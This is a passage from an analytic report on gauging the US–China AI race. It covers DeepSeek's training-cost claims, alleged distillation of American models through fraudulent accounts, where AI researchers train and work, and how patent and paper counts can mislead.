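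The hardware is also hard to identify, because the same weights can run on chips from different makers. The number format is a weak clue. DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support directly, so DeepSeek is less likely to have used 910Cs for pre-training. K3's 4-bit weights don't help in this way because, according to *Kimi K3*, study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot introduced that format only in post-training.

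### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3 and said that its full training had taken 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, those hours would cost $5.576 million. Stanford's AI Index had estimated compute costs of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 is believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. To finish in that many chip-hours, each chip had to average about 330 trillion operations per second. That is 33% of an H800's peak speed at 16 bits, or 17% at 8 bits, and neither would be unusually high.

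Much of V3's cost advantage over Llama came from its design. Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3. Its estimated cost was about 30 times as high, so the difference in parameters leaves a factor of about three unexplained. Cheaper 8-bit arithmetic and different assumptions about chip prices could explain much of that.

The $5.6 million did not cover salaries, the purchase of chips, or earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded the research and experiments. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to 24 times as many chips as it used for this training run. If the run used a fifth of total development compute, the compute alone would have cost about $28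 million at the same rental price, still much less than the estimate for GPT-4's training.

The figure had been public for about a month before it affected the stock market. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. Between January 24 and 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and an index of semiconductor stocks fell 9%. Investors reasoned that if a frontier model cost so little to train, AI companies would need fewer chips than they had planned to buy. A later paper put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning (the stage that rewards good answers) at about $294,000.

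Taboga cautions that other news, including company earnings, also affected share prices on those days. Demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months. When Moonshot released K3 at nearly frontier prices and without a comparable claim about cheap training, Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6%. In Taboga's comparison, the shares of Moonshot's Chinese competitors fell most, with Zhipu AI down 35%.

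Many people in the United States called R1 a "Sputnik moment", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. By 2026 the journal was arguing that China's efficiency gains had not come from engineering alone, citing accusations that Chinese developers had copied from American models. Both readings went beyond the evidence in V3's release. The chip-hours showed that one training run had been cheap, but not how much DeepSeek had spent leading up to it or how much it had relied on other companies' models.

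### Distillation and independent ability

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

A country that lacks the researchers, methods or computing power to develop a model close to the frontier on its own might still release one by distilling a stronger model that its developers can query. It might then fall behind if it lost access to the stronger model, or if that model's developer stopped selling its best models.

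According to testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used another 25,000 accounts (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

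US officials then made similar accusations. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale campaigns" by organizations based mainly in China. On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy for developing AI. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

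China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by the time of publication. It quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Distillation is common, but that doesn't address the charge that companies used fake accounts to get around restrictions.

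### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges can give a rough idea of how much training text each company obtained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Across MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, that is about 7,700 tokens each. The table applies this average to the other companies' exchange counts, which come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by SCSP, a Washington think tank.

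| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 7,700 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Alibaba (April to June 2026) | 28.8 million | 220 billion |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and no outside party has verified them. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. At the same average length per exchange, that would be about 1.2 trillion tokens.

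Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1 into another model. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude was small by that standard. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that this use would have a negligible effect on V4, and that Moonshot and MiniMax used Claude much more broadly. Even so, Moonshot's 26 billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 35 trillion assumed for K3. Text from a stronger model could hardly have replaced K3's pre-training, but it could have made a real difference in post-training, where developers use far less text.

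Experiments with open models suggest how much a student model can gain from distillation. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model, the smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84% in mathematics and 34% in science. Mathematical skill transferred better than scientific knowledge, so an analyst who tested only mathematics would overestimate the smaller models.

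Across a broader range of tasks, Epoch AI concludes, on evidence it calls weak, that distillation may let a developer reach a given level of performance with several times less compute. One example is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Olmo's developers changed other things too, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation in that case. It doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because a developer still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to produce a good reasoning model.

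The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy is harder to support. They cite the scale of the activity since 2024. That scale shows that the companies find other models' outputs useful, but not how much worse their own models would be without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* makes a similar point about Anthropic's figures. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that text from frontier models gives reasoning training a good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

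It is also disputed whether distilled models are as good as they look. The White House wrote in April that they perform comparably on selected benchmarks but don't match the original model's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. If a Chinese model is better at something than every American model its developer could query, copying answers can't fully explain its performance. For models that remain behind, benchmark scores can't separate the developer's own work from what it copied, as SCSP acknowledges.

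American models are also distilled from Chinese ones. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to post-train its model Inkling. An analyst who discounts Chinese models for distillation should do the same for American models where the evidence supports it.

### Attempts to stop distillation

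American companies have begun to cooperate against distillation, and the White House has promised to tell them what the government knows. The State Department has told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. ExecutiveGov reports that the September advisory lists signs of distillation that companies can look for in their traffic and ways to respond.

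Developers can get around account blocks by using intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. SCSP calls these "transfer stations" and notes that many of their customers may have nothing to do with distillation. Developers can also buy conversations that other people have already had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct use. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

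If the American measures worked, the size of any slowdown in Chinese developers' progress would help to show how much they had depended on distillation. But the restrictions on renting chips abroad took effect in November 2026, only two months after the advisory, so an analyst would struggle to tell which had caused a slowdown.

### Models that developers keep back

All these methods require some access to the model, and the leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Outsiders could judge the model's mathematics from the manuscripts, but they couldn't test the model on anything else. Epoch's database also lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians, as unreleased.

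A comparison of public models therefore depends partly on how long each side waits before publishing:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public lag is five months. If American developers wait three months to release a finished model and Chinese developers wait one, the true lag is seven months. If Chinese developers wait four months and American developers wait one, the true lag is two months. These delays are hypothetical. Real ones are difficult to measure because developers rarely announce when they finished a model.

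Chinese developers probably have less reason to wait. Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $35 billion around the time it released K3 and was already discussing another round at $50 billion, so keeping its best model secret would have been expensive. Companies with few chips are also less able to use a secret model for their own research while serving customers with another. Moonshot had so little spare computing capacity after K3's launch that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. However, these arguments concern incentives and would not apply to a model developed for the government.

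The move from open to closed release is better documented but not uniform. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning toward closed releases. Alibaba had published the weights of earlier Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services. Baidu had moved the other way when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. Moonshot still publishes its weights, but K3's license is more restrictive than the standard open-source licenses Moonshot uses for the accompanying software.

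American companies have changed their policies too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep the weights of its next generation of models private, at least at first. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other companies asked Congress not to restrict open models prematurely.

The Chinese government evidently allowed the release of near-frontier weights in the summer of 2026, since Moonshot published the weights of K3. It could still prevent later releases. If it did so privately, outsiders would struggle to tell a government order from a company's decision to sell access instead. Either way, they would not know the parameter count and would have to rely on guesses like the one for Qwen3-Max. They would also have to test the model on its developer's servers, where the developer could change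 it between tests.

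## Where AI researchers train and work

The people who build AI models usually have public careers, even when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Their papers list their names and employers, and many post résumés online. Analysts use these records to estimate how many skilled researchers a country has and whether it is gaining or losing them.

### Counting authors at a conference

Analysts usually start with a leading conference, most often NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), which accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. They sample its authors and look up where each one earned a first degree, went to graduate school and works now. They treat the country of the first degree as a rough sign of origin. This misclassifies anyone who left their home country before university, so a researcher who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as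 American.

The result depends on the conference, the year and the cutoff for "top" researchers. In this invented example, all the authors work in country A or country B:

| Sample | Work in A | Work in B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI conference, 2022, prize-winning papers only | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| General AI conference, 2022, all papers | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| General AI conference, 2025, all papers | 200 | 200 | 50% |
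| Computer vision conference, 2022, all papers | 80 | 120 | 60% |

All four rows could describe the same two countries. A's share fell between 2022 and 2025 even though A gained 80 authors. If 50 of the 120 authors working in A in 2022 had earned their first degrees in B, and nobody had moved the other way, counting by origin would raise B's share from 40% to 65%.

The cutoff matters in real data too. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank at the Paulson Institute, found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work at NeurIPS 2018 but about 25% of the work in a wider tier. MacroPolo calls NeurIPS authors the "top 20%" of researchers, based on the share of papers the conference accepts. That share doesn't show that the authors are better than four-fifths of the world's AI researchers.

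### China's growing share

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared authors at NeurIPS 2019 and 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the shares of researchers by workplace. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites The Economist's count for 2025, in which half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China and nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees had remained there.

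| NeurIPS year | First degree from China | Work at US institutions | Work at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | about 50% | not given | about 35% (50% × 70%) |

City AM reports that the share remaining in China had more than doubled since 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2019 share at 37%, which would mean it had slightly less than doubled. The two counts may differ in how they treat people who went abroad and returned.

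These figures seem to show Chinese researchers turning away from the United States, but most of the change came from growth in China. In 2019, 27% of the authors at US institutions had first degrees from China. By 2022 the figure was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Multiplying by the US share of all authors gives:

2019: 59% × 27% ≈ 16%

2022: 42% × 38% ≈ 16%

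Chinese-educated researchers in the United States therefore made up about the same share of the conference in both years. Their number probably rose, since NeurIPS accepted almost twice as many papers in 2022. But their share of all Chinese-educated authors fell from 56% to about 34%, because the number working in China grew much faster.

### Who stayed and who returned

Sheehan and Zhuang also tracked individual researchers. The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 who had first degrees from China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79% and 92%, but even the low end rules out a mass return by this group.

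The ten who returned had a large effect. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. A head count does not reflect this influence because it counts Yang as only one percent of the sample.

It is too early to tell whether younger researchers will behave differently. The China AI Atlas, an early-stage project that follows researchers with Chinese affiliations, has 164 people in its 2015 cohort and 1,480 in its 2025 cohort. Researchers who study abroad often return only after a research post or a first job, so a snapshot with many recent graduates will miss many future returns.

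Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports a larger change. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. The index's 12-month average of net flow, or arrivals minus departures, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so the United States was still gaining people, but far fewer. Some of the latest drop may be due to a delay in the data, since a move may not appear until the person publishes from a new address.

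Fortune (2026) suggested that China's momentum in AI might be contributing to the decline. Zeki, the company that supplied these data, identifies talent only outside China, so the data can't test that suggestion or support Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. City AM cites a count by the research company Digital Science in which China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

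The effect of American visa policy is also hard to isolate. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in visa renewals after 2018, and a 2021 survey in which 42% of Chinese researchers at universities felt that the US government had racially profiled them. But the pandemic cut travel in the same period, and Chinese companies began to offer better jobs. The measures aimed at Chinese students did not target Indians, yet in MacroPolo's data the share of leading Indian researchers working at home rose from almost none in 2019 to a fifth in 2022. Some of the change in China would therefore probably have happened without the visa restrictions.

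### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

While conference samples cover whole countries, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. Zegart and Johnston updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, adding the papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
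|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known careers | 201 | 271 |
| Careers entirely at Chinese institutions | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Authors who had worked or studied in the US | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The share of authors with purely Chinese careers could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, because 85 of the 356 authors in the update have no known career history. The low figure assumes that none of the 85 spent their whole careers in China, and the high figure assumes that all of them did. The higher end is more likely, since a young engineer who has never left China or published before is hard to trace.

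Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". Zegart and Johnston's study contradicts this. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, whom they call the "key team", are known to have had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with American experience are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations. In the 2025 study, however, 63% of those with American ties had spent just one year in the US.

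Zegart and Johnston use citations to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than people assumed. The key team's median citation count rose from about 700 to 1,200 in a year, but DeepSeek's own papers account for part of that. Citations to those papers reflect the team's success at DeepSeek. Testing whether an analyst could have predicted that success would require counting only citations from before the team joined.

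### What a head count predicts

DeepSeek is the best argument that the number of researchers matters little for a country's best model. Its key team is small enough to fit in a classroom, while Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States. What companies pay also suggests that they value a few people very highly. *The Weakest Link*, a policy paper by the American advocacy group ARI, mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for top researchers in the United States and Chinese recruitment packages with signing bonuses above $400,000.

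However, DeepSeek's 31-person core team had more than 300 coauthors across seven papers, and the company could hire from a large national pool of researchers. A country with ten times as many good researchers has more chances of producing an exceptional team, even if most of those researchers never work on a leading model.

A large supply of engineers matters more for how quickly a country adopts AI. ARI notes that GPT-3 was available to programmers in 2020, but mass adoption of language models began only with ChatGPT's simple interface in late 2022. Companies also need engineers to connect models to their own data and software. ARI puts the number of software engineers in 2023 at 7 million in China and 4 million in the United States. Because China has four times as many people, that is about 5 engineers per 1,000 inhabitants in China and 12 in the United States. The total may better indicate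 how many projects a country can staff, while the rate may better indicate how easily an average company can find an engineer.

*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) measures AI skills directly, using the skills people list on LinkedIn. American workers list AI skills at 2.6 times the global average. The paper's table has no figure for China, and self-reported skills may reflect fashion as much as ability.

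### When AI does part of the research

Counts of researchers become less informative as AI systems take over research work. A model produced the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026, so counting OpenAI's mathematicians would not have predicted how many problems the company could work on at once.

Suppose country A has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 9,000 AI agents, while country B has 2,000 researchers and enough chips for 900 agents. If an agent does as much as a person, A has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and B has 2,900. Chips would then be a better indicator of research capacity than the number of researchers, since A has more than three times B's capacity with half as many people.

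This example assumes that agents can do everything. If people still have to do a quarter of the work, and can't do it any faster, AI can speed up a project at most fourfold, however many agents it uses, and those people become the bottleneck. ARI says that some software companies report needing fewer staff for the same tasks, and that demand for junior engineers could fall while rare talent becomes more valuable. In that case, counts of graduates would lose more of their value as an indicator than counts of leading researchers would. But ARI allows that junior engineers could move to other useful work.

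### Missing researchers and inflated counts

A government that wanted to hide a project could tell its researchers to stop publishing or to leave their employer off their papers. This would barely change national totals. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so the absence of a group the size of DeepSeek's 31-person key team would not be noticeable in China's share. An analyst who tracked those 31 people by name would be much more likely to notice.

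Degree counts can exaggerate a country's strength in AI. ARI cites a projection that China would produce 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States, but most of those fields have little to do with building AI models. Recruitment figures can also exaggerate strength if officials count everyone who signs a contract, including professors who keep their main job abroad. ARI's claim that Chinese programs recruit hundreds of top researchers a year therefore does not mean that hundreds move to China.

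### Travel limits on AI staff

China has long restricted travel by senior officials, executives of state companies and some scientists. In 2026 it extended controls to private AI companies. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. Newtalk notes that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered all the families.

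These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but China has also published new exit rules, which took effect on September 15. They let the authorities bar a citizen from leaving if that person has broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. According to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), people who return after committing crimes abroad that harm national security can face exit bans of six months to three years. The reported approval system, by contrast, applies to people who have not been accused of anything.

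The consultancy Trivium, quoted in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), sees the exit rules as a sign that China is serious about keeping key technology and know-how at home. That is reasonable, but it shows what the government values, not how advanced its technology is. A government might restrict travel because its researchers know an important secret, or because it fears losing them to better-paid jobs abroad. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarizing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials became more worried after Meta bought the AI startup Manus, a deal that China later forced it to undo. This suggests a fear of losing people and companies more than a hidden breakthrough.

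The limits therefore probably have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of a secret frontier model, because China would have reason to impose them with or without one. The choice of people to restrict could be more informative. DeepSeek's engineers are already known to be valuable, but sudden limits on the staff of an obscure laboratory would give analysts a reason to examine it more closely.

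Travel limits will also distort the talent data. Restricted researchers can still publish and appear on author lists, but foreign colleagues will have fewer chances to talk to them about their work. Fewer researchers will be able to take jobs abroad, which will raise the share who stay in China even if the country has become no more attractive. As Bloomberg suggested, ambitious young researchers may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for the government to stop them.

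## Patents and scientific papers

Papers and patents are also public records and are easy to count. China leads the United States in both, with about six times as many patents for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and other content). Its lead shrinks or reverses under some measures of quality.

### What a patent count records

A patent office usually publishes an application about 18 months after the inventor files it, and decides separately whether to grant the patent. An analyst can therefore count either applications or grants. Inventors may file for the same invention in several countries, so analysts often count *patent families*, which group all the filings for one invention.

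The total also depends on which kinds of patent are counted. China's *utility models* protect minor inventions, and its patent office has traditionally checked their paperwork without examining whether the idea is new. China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends* lists 1.93 million applications for invention patents, 2.65 million for utility models and 0.75 million for designs. Counting all three gives a total nearly three times as high as counting only invention patents.

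### The count for generative AI

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, counted more than 38,000 generative AI patents from inventors in China between 2014 and 2023, six times the American number, according to UN News' *China-based inventors lead on global GenAI patents* (2024). WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) found another 43,000 Chinese patent families published in 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of the world total. American patent families grew faster, by 92% a year from 2023 to 2025 compared with 64% for China, so the ratio of Chinese to American families fell by about a quarter.

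Because of the publication delay, even these figures mostly describe inventions from before the middle of 2024. DeepSeek had not yet released R1.

One company can also greatly increase a country's total. Japan's total rose from 398 patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, close to the American figure of about 4,380. Nearly 3,000 of the 2025 families belonged to the telecom and investment company SoftBank, which had filed almost all of them in 2023. Without SoftBank, the total would have been around 850. An analyst who relied on patents would have concluded that Japan had almost caught up with the United States in a field where it has no comparable models or computing power.

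### Subsidies and targets

Chinese local governments began paying companies to patent in 1999, and 29 of 30 provinces had such programs by 2007. Some paid the filing or examination fees. Others paid a reward when the patent office granted the patent, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 in Tibet. Officials also had a reason to want more patents, because Chinese governments used the total as a measure of achievement, according to *Haste Makes Waste*. Employers create a similar incentive when they count patents in promotion decisions.

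*Patent statistics* (Dang and Motohashi, 2015) matched patent records with surveys of large and medium-sized Chinese companies to separate the effect of subsidies from that of research spending. It found that subsidies raised patent counts by more than 30%. An earlier draft gave a smaller increase for a typical company, 23% for applications and 26% for granted patents.

Grants rose as much as applications, which is surprising because examiners should reject weak inventions. The explanation lies in the patents' *claims*, the sentences that define what a patent covers. Every added detail narrows a claim, so a claim to a cup with a handle covers more products than a claim to a ceramic cup with a curved handle and a lid. Dang and Motohashi counted the nouns in each claim and found that rewards for grants led companies to write narrower claims, which are easier to get approved but less valuable.

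Subsidies of this size can't explain China's whole lead. If they inflated the Chinese count by 30%, removing the excess would reduce a six-to-one lead to about 4.6 to one. Dang and Motohashi cite another study in which promotion policies raised companies' tendency to patent by as much as 160%. Correcting for an increase that large would reduce the lead to 2.3 to one. Both studies cover all fields in earlier years, so they give only a rough idea of how much to correct the count for generative AI. Patent counts in Dang and Motohashi's data rose with research spending and financial results, so they contain some real information.

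The evidence on quality is mixed but mostly unfavorable:

- Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Losses from Trade*, found that InnoCom, China's largest subsidy program for industrial innovation, appeared to raise the number of patents and lower their quality. Companies that don't qualify for the subsidy can produce weak patents and sell them to companies that do.
- The economic model in *Haste Makes Waste?*, a presentation of the paper on official targets, attributes 29% of the surge in patents to subsidies based on quantity, along with 56% of the decline in the share of radical inventions.
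- A study of year-end filing rushes, summarized by China IPR, found that patents filed near the end of the year received fewer citations, as one would expect if officials and companies were hurrying to meet annual targets.
- *Could government lead the way?* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. In provincial data from 1995 to 2010, subsidies for the costs of patenting increased both quantity and quality, although the effect weakened over time.

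These results are compatible if early subsidies helped companies with good inventions pay patent fees, while later subsidies mostly attracted applications for inventions that weren't worth patenting without the money.

### What happened when China cut the subsidies

In 2021 China abolished subsidies for filing patents and restricted further aid to invention patents that had been granted. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) describes a plan to cut that aid by at least 25 percentage points a year until it ended.

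Labarbe's *Plural pathways of adaptation* examined 1.8 million patents from 1,256 listed Chinese companies and found almost no change in overall growth after the 2021 subsidy reform. If subsidies had been the main reason for filing, the total should have collapsed. However, the growth rate of invention patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, while that of utility models fell by 7.6 points and turned negative. This divergence was about four times as large among the smallest companies in the sample as among the largest, so small companies had probably depended more on the payments. Unlisted companies, which the study left out, may have depended on them even more.

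National figures for 2025 show the same split. Applications for invention patents rose by 5%, while those for utility models fell by 17%. The end of subsidies is one possible cause. National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) also mentions a crackdown on "irregular" applications, which made up roughly 10% of filings, and stricter examination of utility models.

Changes in grants are harder to interpret because they also depend on how fast the patent office works. SLW's *Chinese invention patent grants down almost 29% in first half of 2025* reports that invention patent grants fell by almost 29% in the first half of 2025. The fall over the whole year was only 7%, so grants in the second half must have been higher than a year earlier.

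China has since adopted a target for "high-value" patents per 10,000 people. Xinhua's *Chinese Mainland Reaches 2.29 mln High-Value Invention Patents in IP Quality Pursuit* (2026) reports that 2.29 million of the 5.32 million invention patents in force at the end of 2025, or 43%, were in this category. The new target is probably better than a raw count, but it gives officials a reason to get as many patents as possible classified as high-value.

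### How the ranking changes with quality

Stanford HAI publishes several measures of both patents and papers. The percentages in the table are shares of the world total, except in the third row.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted in 2024 | 74% | 12% |
| Citations of AI patents by later patents, 2010 to 2024 | 30% | 52% |
| AI patents still uncited ten years after publication | 44% | 19% |
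| English-language AI papers, 2024 | 18% | 7% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 21% | 13% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited of 2024 | 41 | 46 |

An invention that many later patents cite has probably influenced other inventors, and the United States leads by this measure. But comparing the first two rows exaggerates the difference in quality. The first row covers one year, while the second covers 15, and the older patents in it had more time to collect citations. The American share of grants was 43% in 2015, when China's was much smaller.

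The third row addresses this problem by following patents from the date of publication, and American patents still do better. Part of their advantage may come from citation practices. Inventors in every country tend to cite domestic patents, and American rules require applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know about. Dang and Motohashi noted that China's patent office did not record citations in the data they used, so many domestic citations of Chinese patents may be missing. Stanford HAI finds that American patents cite Chinese ones far more often than the reverse, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese patents are mostly worthless.

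Filing in several countries is expensive, so it suggests the owner expects the invention to make money. Only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. WIPO attributes the low share partly to Chinese applicants, who mostly file at home, and partly to how recent the patents are, since owners often add countries later.

China ranks first in both total and international patent applications across all fields, but its share of international applications is much smaller. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) attributes 1.9 million of the world's 3.9 million patent applications, or 49%, to inventors in China. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an inventor can use a single application to start seeking patents in many countries. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) counts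 about 275,900 such applications in 2025. China's patent office received 78,648 of them, or 29%.

Governments can inflate this measure too. China IP Law Update reports that Shanghai paid 50,000 yuan for each foreign patent granted through the treaty. After China cancelled subsidies, its companies filed fewer applications at the major patent offices, according to Managing IP's *Data*.

Owners must also pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, and they usually stop when it is no longer worth the cost. Studies cited by Dang and Motohashi found that patents held by Chinese applicants in China were less valuable by this measure than those held by foreigners. That comparison is unfair to the Chinese applicants, because foreigners tend to file only their best inventions abroad. Chinese applications at the European Patent Office also had shorter lives, which is stronger evidence because the Chinese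 companies had chosen to file those abroad. But renewals take years to observe, so they can't yet be used to produce a useful ranking for generative AI.

### Counting papers

China's lead in papers is smaller than its lead in patents. The database that Stanford HAI uses lists no country for 39% of the AI papers from 2024. If those papers are distributed among countries in the same way as the rest, China's true share is about 29% and the American share about 12%. The data also leave out papers in Chinese, so they probably understate China's total output.

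Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.2 for China and 1.7 for the United States, so the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese paper. China is catching up among the most cited papers. The United States had 64 of the 100 most cited papers from 2021 and 46 of the 100 from 2024, while China rose from 33 to 41. The five-paper gap in 2024 is too small to show which country leads, because a paper with authors in both countries counts for both and the 2024 list may change as citations accumulate.

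Citations within one country complicate these comparisons. Suppose country A publishes 100 papers and country B publishes 300. Each paper cites ten others, eight from its own country and two from the other.

| | Citations from home | Citations from abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Country B | 2,400 | 200 | 2,600 |

Country B leads country A in total citations, so an analyst who suspected that researchers favor papers from their own country might count only foreign citations. A would then lead by three to one, even though researchers in both countries behave identically. A gets more foreign citations only because B publishes more papers that could cite it. A fairer comparison would use citations from third countries.

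### What the leading developers leave out

OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025. The Chinese insurance company Ping An had 2,240 generative AI patent families, and the electricity company State Grid had 1,144. None of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot is among WIPO's 25 largest patent owners. Patents reveal inventions to competitors, and WIPO believes OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed instead.

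Papers also miss much of the work on frontier models. Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 of the 100 most cited papers from 2022 and only six from 2024, though the six must leave out some papers with industry authors, because Google alone contributed to seven. Yet Stanford HAI also found that companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or amount of data for several of their largest systems. The United States produced 59 of the notable models that year and China 35, although China ranks ahead of the United States in patents and papers.

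Patent and paper counts are more useful for judging the breadth of a country's research, and how many companies are trying to apply AI, than for judging its best model.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched Western physics journals for responses to his 1940 discovery, made with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. He found none, and almost nothing on nuclear fission from the physicists who had recently been publishing on it. He concluded that their governments had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

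Flyorov was right, but the silence had other possible explanations. The war had disrupted the delivery of journals. Researchers could have lost interest in fission or moved to other military work, and many nuclear physicists did leave to develop radar.

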